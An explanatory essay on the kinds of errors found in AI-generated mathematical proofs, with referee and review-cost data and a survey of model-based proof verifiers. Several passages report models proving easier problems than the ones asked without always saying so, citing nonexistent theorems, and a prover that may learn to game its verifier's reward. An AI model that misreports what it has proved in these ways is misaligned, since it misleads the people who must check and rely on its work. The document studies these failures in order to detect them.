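Liu describes a relatively harmless error. Rethlas, an AI system in which one agent writes proofs and another referees them, solved a problem about algebraic groups that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to solve. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Because Rethlas requires the writing agent to quote every cited theorem in full, the agent avoided the book and cited a closely related theorem from a survey instead. The survey's proof of that theorem refers back to the book, but the theorem's statement leaves out the part that Rethlas needed.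 A reader can repair the proof in a minute after finding the right theorem in the book, whereas the two proofs for problem 3 may never be repairable.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *QED* that a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were faulty when no separate agent checked them, but they give no figure. In their system, QED, one agent writes each proof, while others check the argument and compare the citations with the exact statements in the sources. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the checkers accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human specialists agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but 17 successes in a row would still be fairly likely if one accepted proof in 20 were wrong.

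Referees in the June round found missing or incorrect references in more than half of the submissions, including many whose mathematics was right. Several solutions to problem 2 followed Schwartz's earlier paper so closely that they reused his labels for points, with either no citation or no acknowledgment of how much came from it. The editors wrote that this would count as plagiarism in a human manuscript. Missing references also make even a correct proof harder to check, because a referee who knows where an argument came from can concentrate on what has changed.

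### A different or easier problem

A common mistake in students' proofs is to confuse two statements that differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". For example, for every whole number there is a larger one, but it does not follow that there is a whole number larger than all the others.

This distinction was central to Paul Nelson's question in the February round, which was whether there is a single function W that works for every object π of a certain type. In some attempts, the model constructed a different W for each π, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. The model stated in some of these attempts, but not in others, that it had solved a weaker problem.

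Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain (a process that jumps at random between states) that visits each state with a prescribed probability in the long run. The models used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. If state B should be a third as likely as state A, the algorithm accepts a proposed jump from A to B one time in three and always accepts a jump back. This method works for any prescribed probabilities, so Williams had excluded it by requiring that the chain's rules not refer to the formulas for those probabilities. In other attempts, the models replaced the polynomials in the question with simpler, related ones for which a published paper already had the answer.

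The resulting proof may be correct in every line, so a referee who checks only the argument will find nothing wrong. An and colleagues saw models change a quantifier, add an assumption, weaken a conclusion or prove a special case under the name of the full theorem. Their remedy is to compare the statement proved with the original word by word. This is quick, but it works only when someone else wrote the problem first. It does not help with a paper in which the model chose its own theorem, and it would not have caught the Aletheia proof that kept the wording of question 5 but took one of its terms in an outdated sense. (Formal proofs have their own version of this problem when the statement in the computer language does not match the intended theorem.)

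### Local steps that never fit together

If we cut a Möbius band into short pieces, each piece has two sides, and we can paint one red and the other blue. But no choice of colors will match all the way round, because the whole band has only one side. A model-written proof can fail in a similar way, when each step works locally but the steps don't fit together and the conclusion is false.

Mohammed Abouzaid's question in February had this structure, although the conclusion was true. It asked whether one can smooth a surface made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space, with corners at the vertices and creases along the edges, while preserving a geometric property. The best attempts correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each vertex, using essentially the same argument as the human proof. But they then treated the edges separately and concluded that the surface was smooth.

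One attempt included the false claim that the regions around the edges could be chosen not to overlap the regions around the vertices. This is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. In another, smoothing the vertices changed the shape of the nearby edges, so the method for edges no longer applied. Before he found either mistake, Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap, because the argument involved separate choices at each vertex and edge, with no discussion of whether they were compatible. He judged that both proofs could be repaired, but only with long calculations.

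The disagreement over Aletheia's proof for the same question was about this step too. None of the seven experts said the argument contained an error, but most found parts of it vague. Five thought a specialist could fill in the details in a minor revision, and two considered the proof incomplete.

### Circular arguments and missing cases

A circular argument, or loop in the dependency graph, is easy to notice in a short text, but a citation can hide it. Larry Guth's problem in the June round was to prove a limit on certain maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement to be proved, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and easily derived the rest from it. That paper contains no such statement, so the proof assumed what it was meant to prove. All three referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the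 citation would have had no reason to object.

Missing cases are a more familiar fault. Suppose A, B and C are points on a circle with center O, and we want to prove that the angle BOC is twice the angle BAC. If O lies inside the angle BAC, the diameter from A divides that angle into two parts, and we can prove the claim for each part and add the results. If O lies outside the angle, we have to subtract instead. If a proof includes only the addition case, every sentence in it may be correct, but it covers only some positions of the three points.

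In research-level proofs, the case a model leaves out tends to be the hard one. On problem 6 in June, Momus divided the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and finished with an unjustified claim. In February, Nikhil Srivastava asked about an inequality for polynomials of any degree, and only one attempt dealt with degree four and above.

### Errors that have become rarer

Models make far fewer elementary mistakes than they did a year or two ago. By the summer of 2025, the best ones could write correct proofs for most Olympiad problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on elementary material more systematically in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only Euclid's definitions, his axioms and the propositions already proved.

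Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times. Another model checked the proofs, and two human experts then reviewed every proof it had marked as wrong and a sample of those that took a different approach from Euclid's. The experts confirmed 9, 7 and 10 errors in the three runs, or about 2% of the proofs. The errors were mostly in longer propositions. In the standard English edition, the human proofs of these propositions average 755 words, compared with 153 words for the ones where Opus used exactly the same references as Euclid.

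No proposition went wrong in all three runs, and only four went wrong in two, so the errors were mostly slips that a second attempt would usually have avoided. The same check found no errors in one run each of two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Human experts did not confirm these results, but their review of the Opus proofs had changed only a few of the automatic verdicts. A bigger limitation is that the models have almost certainly seen Euclid's own proofs in training, since those proofs are among the most widely reproduced texts in mathematics.

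On research problems, models have become more successful but still make the same kinds of errors. In February, public models answered about two of ten questions correctly in the organizers' tests, and in June ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five of ten. The two sets of problems are different, so the comparison is rough. When the June models failed, they cited results that do not exist, left out conditions or asserted the hardest step without proving it. Models make these errors when they reach the limit of what they can prove, so a stronger model will presumably make them on harder problems.

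### Why the weak step is hard to see

A referee who cannot check every line of a human-written paper can use the writing to decide where to look. Authors tend to give the most space to the hardest step and to hedge where they are unsure. For example, Hairer's own solution includes a tempting calculation that leads to the right answer. He labels it an incomplete heuristic, gives two reasons why it is not a proof, and proves the result another way.

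Model-written proofs offer fewer of these signals, and some of the signals are misleading. In the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues found that submissions often gave meticulous detail for routine parts and little for the most difficult steps. One included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another, on problem 8, was clear for most of its length but covered the most important step in a single vague paragraph. An and colleagues observed the same pattern.

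In the Euclid proofs, about 40% of the AI's references were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's own, and Opus used 568 words on average, compared with 314 in the human text. Longer proofs with more elementary justification look more careful, and the Euclid ones were usually correct. But after reading ten pages of such proofs, a referee may be less suspicious of a crucial step.

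Referees can adapt, for example by treating a sudden loss of detail as a warning. That would have worked for problem 8 but not for ChatGPT's proof about long-run distributions, which correctly named the key point and then cited a theorem for it with one condition wrong. The editors thought that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, saw something similar when a model did the checking. Among 21 proofs for the February questions, the model identified eight of the ten invalid ones, and the two it missed presented false claims in a rigorous-looking form. Nobody has tested human referees by giving them the same flawed argument in two styles and measuring how often they find the flaw.

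Some ways of finding errors do not depend on style. Srivastava noticed that one proof of his inequality never used the assumption that the polynomials have only real roots. The inequality is false without that assumption, so the proof had to be wrong. Weinberger pointed to a known example that satisfies everything a family of proofs had used, which ruled out all of them. On Guth's problem, a referee rejected two of Momus's inequalities by changing the scale. Doubling every edge of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size. Only this last test needs no special knowledge of the field.

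Human mathematicians make nearly all of the same mistakes. They forget hypotheses, overlook cases, and call things standard that are not, and some of the human solutions in the June round needed revision after a referee read them. Precise citations of theorems that the source does not contain seem unusual to the models' proofs, as does such careful justification of steps that nobody would question. A model's proof also has no author who remembers which step caused trouble. It is harder to say how often humans make each kind of error. First Proof does not allow a comparison, because its contributors submitted only problems they had already solved, and in the second round a specialist checked every human solution before the models began.

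## When is checking, and not generating, the limiting step?

Checking is the limiting step when candidate proofs arrive faster than qualified people can read them. Suppose the specialists in a field can read 100 proofs a month between them, and 5% of the proofs they receive are valid, so they accept about five a month. If a model writes ten times as many proofs of the same quality, they will still accept about five. If the valid share rises to 10%, they will accept about ten.

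For many hard problems, generating is still the limiting step. The model behind OpenAI's October release tried about 4,000 problems, and the company released nothing on roughly 3,600 of them, so more referees would not have helped with those.

### The cost of writing a proof and the cost of reading one

Leech and colleagues estimate that the three hours of computing behind an average October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Running times vary widely among other systems. In Liu's examples, Rethlas took 44 minutes to solve its problem about algebraic groups, while Pharos, a newer group of agents, took 20 hours to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry. In the June round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote ten submissions for $117, or about $12 each, which is usually less than the cost of an hour of a specialist's time.

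Reading times are much harder to measure. Mathematics journals commonly take months to referee a paper, and sometimes more than a year, but the manuscript spends most of that time waiting for a busy referee to start reading. Journals do not normally record how many hours the reading takes. Trombetti (2026), who works in the field, gives a hypothetical example in *ProofForum* of a mathematician who takes "several days" to understand an AI-generated argument, find a gap and repair it.

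As a rough estimate, if a specialist needs three working days per result, reading the main argument for all 372 October results would take 1,116 days, or about five working years. Producing them took about 1,100 hours of computing. On these assumptions, a result takes about eight times as long to read as to produce. This ratio understates the problem because a company can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, while a narrow subject may have only a dozen people who can judge a new proof, and they have other work.

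Checking one result sometimes requires checking others. One of the October papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and, as Leech and colleagues point out, depends on two other new results from the same release.

### More papers for the same moderators

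Mathematicians post most of their new papers on arXiv, a free preprint server, before journals referee them. Volunteer moderators decide whether each submission is fit to post, but they do not check its proofs. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The second doubling took two years, compared with eight for the first. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

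On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with at most three active submissions at a time. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers, and said that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 404 Media, 2026). Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures. The total can still grow if more people submit, and in October submissions rose to a record 42,152 (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

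Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the growth of the scientific record to the time of volunteer moderators, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected submissions also count toward the limit, so the cap penalizes authors for submissions that never appear. These are real drawbacks, but without a cap, the moderators' time would still limit how quickly papers appear, and everyone would face longer delays.

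The figures cover every field, and Avasthi notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, so the figures are weak evidence about mathematics in particular. The cap would not have affected the October release, because OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. At two papers a month, one submitter would have needed 30 years to post them all on arXiv.

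### Correct answers to the wrong question

The amount of reading a batch of proofs requires depends heavily on p, the share that is valid. Companies usually announce their successes without saying how many failures somebody had to read. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published both their successes and their failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

From December 2 to 9, 2025, they ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia on the 700 problems that an online database of Erdős's questions then listed as open. They said that they could not have evaluated an answer to every one, so they relied on Aletheia's own checking to narrow the field, and it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant topics, quickly reduced these to 27. A smaller group of specialists then examined the 27 closely. Twelve of the 212 answers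 were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misread question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two ways of combining functions, and nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions. In other cases, the database or Erdős had left something out, which made the problem too easy.

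Even the 13 successes were not all new. Aletheia found five of the solutions in the literature and worked out another four that turned out to exist already, including one to a problem nearly identical to a 2012 selection-test question for China's Olympiad team. The remaining four solutions appeared to be new, but the specialists thought none of them would make a research paper by itself.

So p depends on what the reader is looking for. Readers had to get through about three of the 200 answers to find one that was technically correct, 15 to find one that answered the intended question, and 50 to find one that was apparently new. The longest and hardest part of the work was searching the literature and establishing what Erdős had meant, rather than checking the logic. During that search, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four.

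Human verdicts also varied. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" at one important point. Four accepted the phrase and one considered it too loose. They debated it and still disagreed, so the paper uses the answer from a different run.

We can't tell from the study how often Aletheia solves open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the existing literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Nobody graded the answers that Aletheia held back either, and some of those may have been correct. Models have improved greatly since December 2025, but a better model doesn't guarantee a higher p, because p also depends on the problems, and people tend to give stronger models harder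 ones.

### The review-cost formula

Filtering the candidates before a specialist reads them can save a lot of time. The filter might be a model verifier, meaning a language model that judges whether a proof is correct, or a quick look by a non-specialist, as in the Erdős study. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the reading that remains. It uses three quantities:

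- p is the share of candidate proofs that are valid.
- R is the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects.
- F is the share of valid proofs that the filter rejects by mistake. Each of these is a false rejection.

Start with N candidates, of which pN are valid and (1 − p)N are invalid. The filter keeps p(1 − F)N of the valid proofs. It also lets through (1 − p)(1 − R)N invalid ones, the false passes. A specialist has to read both groups, because after filtering they look alike. Dividing the total by the number of valid proofs kept gives

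readings per valid proof kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F)).

The 1 is the reading of the valid proof itself, and the fraction is the number of invalid proofs read along the way.

Among 1,000 candidate proofs with p = 5%, 50 are valid and 950 are invalid. Without a filter (R = F = 0), specialists read all 1,000, or 20 per valid proof. A filter that rejects half of the invalid proofs (R = 50%) and 5% of the valid ones (F = 5%) passes 475 invalid proofs and, on average, 47.5 valid ones. Specialists then read an average of 522.5 proofs, or 11 per valid proof. If R rises to 90% and F stays at 5%, only 95 invalid proofs pass, and specialists read 3 proofs per valid one.

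The same filters give different results for other values of p:

| Valid share p | No filter | R = 50%, F = 5% | R = 90%, F = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 53 | 11 |
| 5% | 20 | 11 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Even an excellent filter saves less than one reading per valid proof when half of the candidates are valid. If only 1% are valid, a filter that catches 90% of bad proofs still leaves specialists about ten bad proofs to read for every valid one. Real filters can catch fewer. On research-level problems, the best filter that Nie and colleagues tested caught about 62% of bad proofs (R) when the share of valid proofs it wrongly rejected (F) was held to 5%. If 5% of candidates are valid (p), specialists using that filter would need 8.5 readings per valid proof.

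A filter can discard many valid proofs and still leave specialists with few proofs to read for each valid one. With p = 5%, R = 90% and F = 50%, they read only 4.8 proofs per valid one, which looks almost as good as 3, but the filter has discarded 25 of the 50 valid proofs. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, since a filter that rejects everything is right 95% of the time but finds no valid proofs. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on F first, then look for the highest R within that limit.

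The formula counts readings but ignores how long each one takes. An invalid proof may take less time to read than a valid one because the reader can stop at the first fatal error. If a valid proof takes three days and an invalid one half a day, then at p = 5% with no filter, the reading time per valid proof is 3 + 19 × 0.5 = 12.5 days, compared with 60 if every reading took three days. But some wrong proofs take longer than right ones, as the First Proof referees discovered when they tried to prove a missing step themselves.

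If a person must read every proof we accept, specialists have to read each valid proof at least once, however good the filter is. If a model improves until all of its proofs are valid, specialists will no longer waste time on invalid ones, but they will have more valid ones to read. Better models can therefore make the bottleneck worse.

### Results that are cheap to check

Some results take very little time to check, whether a person or an AI produced them. One is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant, a formula built from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place.

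The map that Levent Alpöge found with Claude has three variables and degree 7. Checking it requires calculating nine derivatives, confirming that the determinant they form is a nonzero constant, and confirming that two different points give the same output. A patient student could do this without knowing how the map was found, and others completed a check in Isabelle within a day.

A Hadamard matrix is just as easy to check. It is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+ form one of order 4. Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. A construction for order 428 in 2005 left 668 as the smallest unsolved case. Liu reports that on August 12, 2026, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, assisted by Claude, announced matrices for order 668 and the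 11 other missing orders below 2,000.

Checking a grid of order 668 means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million comparisons of signs, and a laptop can do this in seconds. Generating the grid, not checking it, was the limiting step for 21 years, because there are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill it in. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes order 668 in a collection of open problems selected so that a program can check any proposed solution. Another problem in the collection asks for a certain kind of curve with many points whose coordinates are fractions, and a program can check each point by substituting it into the curve's equation.

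Such results seem to be a minority. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the October results as counterexamples, and most of the others need a person or a proof assistant to follow a general argument.

Some counterexamples and constructions are also hard to check. The model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is a counterexample of a kind, but nine mathematicians worked on verifying and explaining it, because checking it requires a proof that the construction has as many unit distances as claimed. In August, Alpöge used Claude to construct a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. The construction took 108 pages. According to Liu, another mathematician then wrote a separate exposition, and a third formalized the proof in Lean.

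Even after a very simple counterexample has been checked, it is often unclear whether it disproves what the author meant. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on randomly chosen conjectures and describes counterexamples as small as a ring of five points. One model offered a graph with a single point and no lines as a "literal counterexample". Several answers also listed changes to the conjecture that would rule the counterexample out. Anyone can check a counterexample this small in a minute, but only someone who knows the subject can say whether the author just forgot to exclude a trivial case.

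### Releasing proofs that nobody has checked

Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Cohn's warning that producing AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto the research community. By the formula, if someone releases unfiltered proofs with p = 5%, other people have to read 20 proofs for each valid one, while a good filter would reduce that to three. At half a day per wrong proof, skipping the filter saves the person releasing the proofs a little computing but takes up another eight and a half days of specialists' time.

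Nearly fifty years ago, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read it, criticized it and put it to use. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton argue that a flood of unexamined papers will use up the attention this process depends on, and that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to the community. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman similarly objects to the idea that OpenAI's problems counted as "solved" on the day of the release, before anyone outside the company had time to verify the solutions.

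Trombetti defends releasing unchecked proofs, at least in a place meant for them. He has posted AI-generated papers on open problems in group theory to ProofForum, a site he developed for this purpose, and states that he has not checked every detail. A reader might confirm a proof, find an error, recognize a known result, or notice a useful argument in a failed paper. Publishing failed attempts also saves computing, because others can see what a model has already tried.

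Early release can also bring a proof to the readers who need the least time to understand it. After the October release, Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a favorite technique of his, and two papers that used it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. An editor choosing referees might have thought of him for one problem but perhaps not both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects a larger benefit if the relevant mathematicians come to understand the ideas in all 372 results. He writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that they could then do many new things with those ideas.

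The case for early release depends on readers being free to ignore the papers. Nobody has to open a ProofForum paper labeled as unchecked, whereas arXiv's moderators must handle every submission, and a journal editor must find someone to read a paper or reject it without a full review. Specialists also face pressure to check a prominent claim to have solved a famous problem, because they need to know whether to continue their own work. Cohn's objection therefore applies most strongly to people who announce a solution, take credit for it and leave the checking to others.

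Requiring a complete human check before any release would be too strict. At three days each, the roughly 215 October problems without complete Lean proofs would keep one full-time reader busy for almost three years, and no single reader would be qualified to judge them all. Asking whoever releases a proof to run a good filter first, and to state what nobody has checked, would take far less work.

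## Can language models check the proofs themselves?

Language models can find real mistakes in research proofs, including some that the authors and other models missed, but they also accept many wrong proofs. At present they are better at reducing how much specialists have to read than at replacing them. The size of that reduction depends largely on how people set up the check.

### A single reading

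The simplest verifier is a language model prompted once to grade a proof. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which tells the model that it is an expert proof grader, gives it a problem and a proof, and asks for a whole-number score from 0 to 7, an explanation and a list of errors.

A model that solves problems well may still grade proofs badly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. In a test cited in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), it graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy.

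A verifier does better when it has a correct solution for comparison. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested a verifier with and without reference material. Without it, the verifier labeled a flawed proof of a problem from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, "essentially correct" and gave it 7 out of 7. With it, the verifier found that an important inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1. Without the reference material, it scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average. Open problems have no reference solutions, so a verifier for research has to work without one.

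### How lenient are model verifiers?

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human graders at checking mathematical proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at upper-undergraduate to early-graduate level, in ten subjects from analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two of them graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

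A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The humans passed 67.7% of the proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient model, passed 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the humans at 72.2%, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 proofs, it rejected about 83 of the 677 that the humans passed and passed about 128 of the 323 that they failed. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best overall agreement with the humans but still passed 38% of the proofs they had failed. Llama passed 75% of those proofs.

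Sometimes a verifier identified a fatal flaw and gave credit anyway. One problem asked for a function g for which the integral of |g|^q is finite when q equals a given number p and infinite for every other q. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly found that one proposed g fails because the integral is also finite for every q below p, but it gave the proof 0.5. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message, while the humans gave them 0.

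A score of 0.5 is not a pass, and the human grading scale also allows it for a proof with significant flaws, so it is less damning than it sounds. The order of the requests may also have mattered. Gonzalez and colleagues asked each verifier for a score alone and only then asked it to justify the score, so the model may have found the flaw after scoring the proof. Asking for the errors first would avoid this.

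The false passes are more worrying. In one algebra problem, the statement to prove was false, and nearly every verifier gave a score of 0.9 to model-written "proofs" of it. One of these proofs included the false claim that the polynomials in two variables, x and y, form a principal ideal domain. If they did, there would be polynomials r and s with rx + sy = 1, since x and y have no common factor. But rx + sy is 0 when x and y are both 0, so it cannot equal 1.

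Most of these verifiers are 2025 models, and newer ones presumably pass fewer bad undergraduate proofs. Human grades are not exact either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put errors into solutions to US Olympiad problems and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts' scores matched 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts reached 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models in the study.

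### A checker that has not seen the author's reasoning

When a model checks a proof it has just written, its context (the text it works from) still contains the reasoning that led to any bad step. Liu reports that such self-checking reduces errors only mildly. Rethlas therefore gives its referee agent a fresh context for every submission, with the written proof and its references but nothing about how the author agent produced the proof. The referee returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair. The author agent keeps its own context, including its failed attempts, and revises the proof until both lists are empty.

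Having a model check a proof in a fresh context follows the same logic as human refereeing, and it sometimes stops bad proofs. On the matroid problem that Danus later solved, three runs of Rethlas produced drafts, and the referee accepted none of them. But Rethlas also plans, searches the literature and keeps notes, so we can't tell from its successes how much the fresh context contributes.

A fresh reader can still be too lenient, and this matters more as systems grow. The Danus graph for the matroid problem contained 3,157 facts that a verifier had accepted, and the main theorem relied on 499 of them. If 1% of the accepted facts were false, we would expect about five of those 499 to be false. Liu lists occasional false passes among the limitations of Danus.

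### Voting

A model may give different verdicts on the same proof. Asking it many times and counting the votes removes some of this randomness but does not correct a consistent misjudgment. Suppose a model objects to a subtly flawed proof in two of every 16 readings, and to a difficult but valid proof in three of every 16. More readings will measure these rates more precisely, but the valid proof will still look worse than the flawed one.

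Nie and colleagues found a limit to how much voting improves proof checking by gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model from OpenAI. They allowed at most 5% of valid proofs to be rejected. On a set of First Proof solutions, 16 votes then caught about 36% of the invalid proofs, and 64 votes did no better.

One could instead reject a proof after a single negative vote. This catches more errors but can discard many valid proofs. If each reading independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the chance that at least one of 16 readings rejects it is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

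### Training a verifier, and then a prover

Another approach is to train a model specifically to check proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, was an influential early example. DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded and rewarded it for matching their scores. A verifier can give the right score while listing problems that the proof doesn't have, so DeepSeek also had a model check whether the listed problems were real.

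They then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a prover. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so they ran the verifier many times on new proofs to create more training data. The resulting model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

With this method, the prover may learn to write proofs that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are correct. If the verifier tends to accept a certain kind of gap, training will reward proofs that contain it.

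### Splitting a proof into self-contained claims

A verifier that reads a long proof all at once has to keep track of every assumption. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this burden by having a model rewrite the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. They call the result a pseudo-formal proof. Each module lists the others it relies on, so the modules form a dependency graph. The model then checks each module separately, taking as given the conclusions of any modules it relies on. In a final request, a model combines the error reports and picks out the ones that matter.

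One example is an attempted solution to an Olympiad problem. An early part of the proof shows that a set S never contains both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the earlier result only roughly, but the module puts the exact premise next to the argument that misuses it.

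The translation can be wrong. A model might fill a gap in the original proof without marking the addition, and the checker would then approve a proof that the author didn't write. To reduce this risk, the system can compare the translation with the original and correct any differences.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on submissions from the June round of First Proof. They left out one system whose proofs had many errors, and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. The remaining sample had 13 flawed proofs, with 24 errors in all, and three correct ones. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors (about 13) when it read each proof as a whole and 66% (about 16) when it checked by module. Additional runs raised the module figure to 71% but hardly helped the whole-proof reading. With either method, roughly three quarters of the model's objections matched something the referees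 had reported.

Finding three more errors is a modest gain, and three correct proofs are too few to estimate how often the method would reject valid research. Using only proofs on which referees agreed probably also excluded some of the hardest cases. In a separate test, the team ran a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. It missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight module-by-module runs.

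### OSVerify

Nie and colleagues also split proofs, but they keep the original text and separate the search for errors from the decision about whether each error matters. Their system, OSVerify, works in four steps:

1. *Recursive splitting.* Call the whole proof u₁. A model chooses a suitable place to divide it into two consecutive parts, u₂ and u₃. It then divides u₂ into u₄ and u₅, and u₃ into u₆ and u₇. Splitting stops at a fixed depth, normally these two levels, or earlier if the model thinks a part is too small to divide. The system keeps the larger pieces as well, so there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.
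2. *Error proposal.* For each piece, a model receives the problem, the whole proof and the piece to concentrate on, and lists possible errors. For each one it has to quote the passage, explain why it fails, and explain how the failure affects the conclusion. The model may object that the whole proof is incomplete only when it examines u₁, because any smaller piece would look incomplete.
3. *Error validation.* In a separate request, a model receives the problem, the whole proof and a single proposed error e. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial, where a substantial error is one that invalidates the proof. The system repeats this 16 times, and p(e) is the share of verdicts that call the error substantial.
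4. *The maximum rule.* The score of the proof is s = max p(e), the highest value for any proposed error, or 0 if there are none. OSVerify rejects the proof if s reaches a threshold t.

Suppose the model proposes three errors, which are rated substantial in 1, 2 and 15 of 16 verdicts respectively. The average is 6 out of 16, which might not look serious, but the maximum is 15 out of 16. Using the maximum makes sense because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof. However, each additional false alarm gives a valid proof another chance of a high error score, so the validator has to be good at dismissing false objections.

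Nie and colleagues trained a version of the validator for this, using 1,687 proposed errors from contest proofs. For valid proofs, they labeled every proposed error as a false alarm. For invalid ones, a model that could see a reference solution voted five times on each proposed error, and they kept those judged substantial in at least three votes. They then rewarded the validator whenever its verdict, reached without the reference solution, matched the label.

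They tested OSVerify on three sets of proofs with known verdicts. The Putnam set has 58 invalid and 50 valid proofs. Hard2Verify has 163 invalid and 37 valid solutions to contest problems. FirstProof-Eval has 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to the 20 First Proof problems. They deliberately used weak models, to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the verifier to solve. The table gives the percentage of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones:

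| Model and method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single reading | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| gpt-5-mini, single reading | 0 | 66.3 | 0 |
| gpt-5-mini, 16 votes | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

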